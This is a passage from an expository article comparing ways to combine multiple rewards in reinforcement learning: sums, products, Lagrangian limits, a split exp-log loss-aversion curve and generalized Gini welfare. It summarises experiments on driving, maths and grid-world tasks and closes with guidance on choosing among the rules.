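Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared limits with a product more directly. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path. The benchmark score multiplies several pass-or-fail checks, such as avoiding at-fault collisions, by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. They trained one version to maximize this score and another to maximize the weighted average, with the requirement that three of the checks pass 99 percent of the time.

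| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | **0.954** | 0.490 |
| Benchmark score (product) | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Limits | **0.957** | **0.928** | 0.796 | **0.774** |

Training on the product lowered it, while training with limits raised it. Girgis and colleagues explain that failing any check makes the whole reward zero, which removes much of the signal that training needs. With limits, the model still gets credit for passing some of the checks, though progress was slower.

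The model still missed its limits. It stayed on the drivable area 92.8 percent of the time instead of the required 99 percent, and 83 percent in a harder set of artificial scenes. A limit enforced with multipliers is a target for training, so someone has to test whether the finished model meets it.

If GRPO combines the rewards before normalizing them, raising one multiplier changes the spread of the total and therefore the effective weight of every other reward. Girgis and colleagues instead normalize each reward separately before combining them. On school mathematics problems, they made short answers the main goal and set constraints on correctness and format. With separate normalization, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 73.1 percent when the rewards were combined first.

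A limit can also encourage an agent to cause as much harm as the limit allows. In a small grid world, Girgis and colleagues let agents step on lava in at most 1 percent of cases. With separate normalization, the rate of violations rose towards that limit during training. The method should do this if the limit is right, but it leaves no margin if the limit is too loose.

Limits don't always prevent a loss. Lu and Jiang tested nine methods, including Lagrange multipliers and a softened worst-case rule that concentrates on whichever objective is furthest behind. On one Qwen2.5 model, these two had the highest final accuracy, about 0.44 compared with 0.36 for the weighted sum. But their accuracy had still fallen at least 10 percentage points from its peak, and their answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached an accuracy of 0.42.

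### A curve that penalizes losses

Setting a limit requires knowing what level is acceptable. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a rule that strongly protects low values without needing a threshold. They transform each value x and add the results. The version that worked best, which they call split-function exp-log loss aversion, is

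f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

The two parts meet smoothly at zero, where the effective weight is 1. As x rises above zero, the weight falls slowly, reaching 0.1 when x is 9. As x drops below zero, the weight rises quickly, to about 20 at −3 and 22,000 at −10. If one value falls from 0 to −5, the other has to rise from 0 to about 10⁶⁴ to make up for it.

For positive values, this is the product rule with each zero point moved down to −1. In the table of four options, it picks C. But it ranks (0, 4) above (1, 1), so an agent can still give up everything it could have gained on one value. The rule mainly prevents large losses below zero, and it depends on the units as well as the zero point.

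Smith and colleagues tested the rule in four small grid worlds. In each, one reward encouraged the agent to finish a task quickly and another discouraged side effects, such as dropping bottles, pushing a box into a corner or leaving doors open. A separate score, which the agent didn't receive, penalized lasting damage. The alternative method first raised the side-effects value to a set threshold and only then considered the task.

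After 5,000 training episodes, the thresholded method did as well as possible on all four tasks, so the new rule could improve only how agents behaved while learning. It did so in the task with breakable bottles, where some thresholded agents stopped getting better at deliveries around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. Agents could get stuck because one carrying two bottles might drop one, so every way of finishing the task risked missing the threshold. In the box-pushing task, the thresholded method did better than the new rule.

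Rescaling the rewards gave mixed results, although the researchers had expected it to hurt the thresholded method more than the new rule. When they multiplied the side-effects rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, the new rule did significantly better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. In a further test, they rounded the values coarsely before applying the curve, so that small improvements no longer counted. The new rule's advantage with breakable bottles disappeared, which supported their explanation for the faster learning.

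They also tried leaving the task reward unchanged and replacing the side-effects reward with minus its square. This did worse than a plain sum because the formula is meant for a side-effects reward that is never positive. In these tasks, an agent could earn a positive side-effects reward by repairing some damage, and the formula turned that reward into a penalty.

### Weights that depend on rank

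Generalized Gini welfare is another compromise between the sum and the minimum. It sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

w₁ × (lowest value) + w₂ × (second-lowest value) + …, where w₁ > w₂ > …

With two values, a weight of 0.5 on the lower one gives an ordinary sum, and a weight of 1 gives the minimum. For the four options above, the rule picks A if that weight is below about 0.55, C if it is between 0.55 and 0.8, and B if it is higher. Like the minimum, the rule needs comparable scales and zero points, because otherwise the ranks are meaningless.

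Under a weighted sum that gives more weight to the lower value, a tiny loss never blocks a huge gain, as it can under the minimum. With weights of 0.7 for the lower value and 0.3 for the higher, losing one unit of the lower value lowers the score as much as losing about 2.3 units of the higher one. This rate stays the same however low the lower value falls, so (0, 4), which scores 1.2, ranks above (1, 1), which scores 1. The rule therefore allows a value to fall to zero if the other gains enough.

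In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) train one network to follow this rule for many sets of weights, so that users can choose the weights later. As with the product, the agent needs to remember past rewards.

They also claim that at least one of the best policies under this rule is always best under some weighted sum too. This is true if random mixtures are allowed, but it can fail without them. For example, with a weight of 0.9 on the lower value, the rule picks option B, but either A or C scores higher than B under any weighted sum.

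In three simulated tasks, including one about protecting both sea otters and the abalone they eat, methods trained to maximize Gini welfare scored higher on it than the alternatives. Because they were trained on that same score, this is weak evidence that the rule itself is fairer. Evenness alone can also be misleading, since in a resource-gathering task two of the other methods produced fairly even results but performed poorly overall.

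### Choosing among the rules

A sum works best when the units are interchangeable and losing one value entirely would be acceptable, as with two health programmes that both save lives. If nobody can say how the units compare, a product makes more sense, provided that zero on each value's scale marks a real loss and the agent can trade the values off gradually or by randomizing between options. With hundreds of values, or a few options that can't be mixed, a product may protect each value too little.

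The minimum suits systems that are only as good as their weakest part. Strengthening one link of a chain is useless if another is about to break. But the values must be measured in comparable units, and if one value is nearly impossible to improve, the agent may put all its resources into it. Rank-based weights are better when the other values still matter, for example when a clinic wants to shorten its longest waits without ignoring everyone else's.

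Limits work best when someone can name the level that matters, such as the maximum safe dose of a drug. The designer has to check that some policy can meet all the limits at once. If none can, the multipliers keep rising, and someone has to decide which limit to relax. The split-function curve is an option when no such level is known, values can fall below a meaningful zero, and mistakes during learning do serious harm.

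Some values have a minimum acceptable level but are also worth increasing beyond it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) subtracts each required level from its reward, so zero marks the minimum. A designer could do the same before multiplying, and reject any option that scores below zero on any value. With minimums of 2, this rules out A and gives B, C and D products of 4, 6 and 0, so the agent picks C. Applying the minimums and then adding led to D, which leaves the second value at its minimum.
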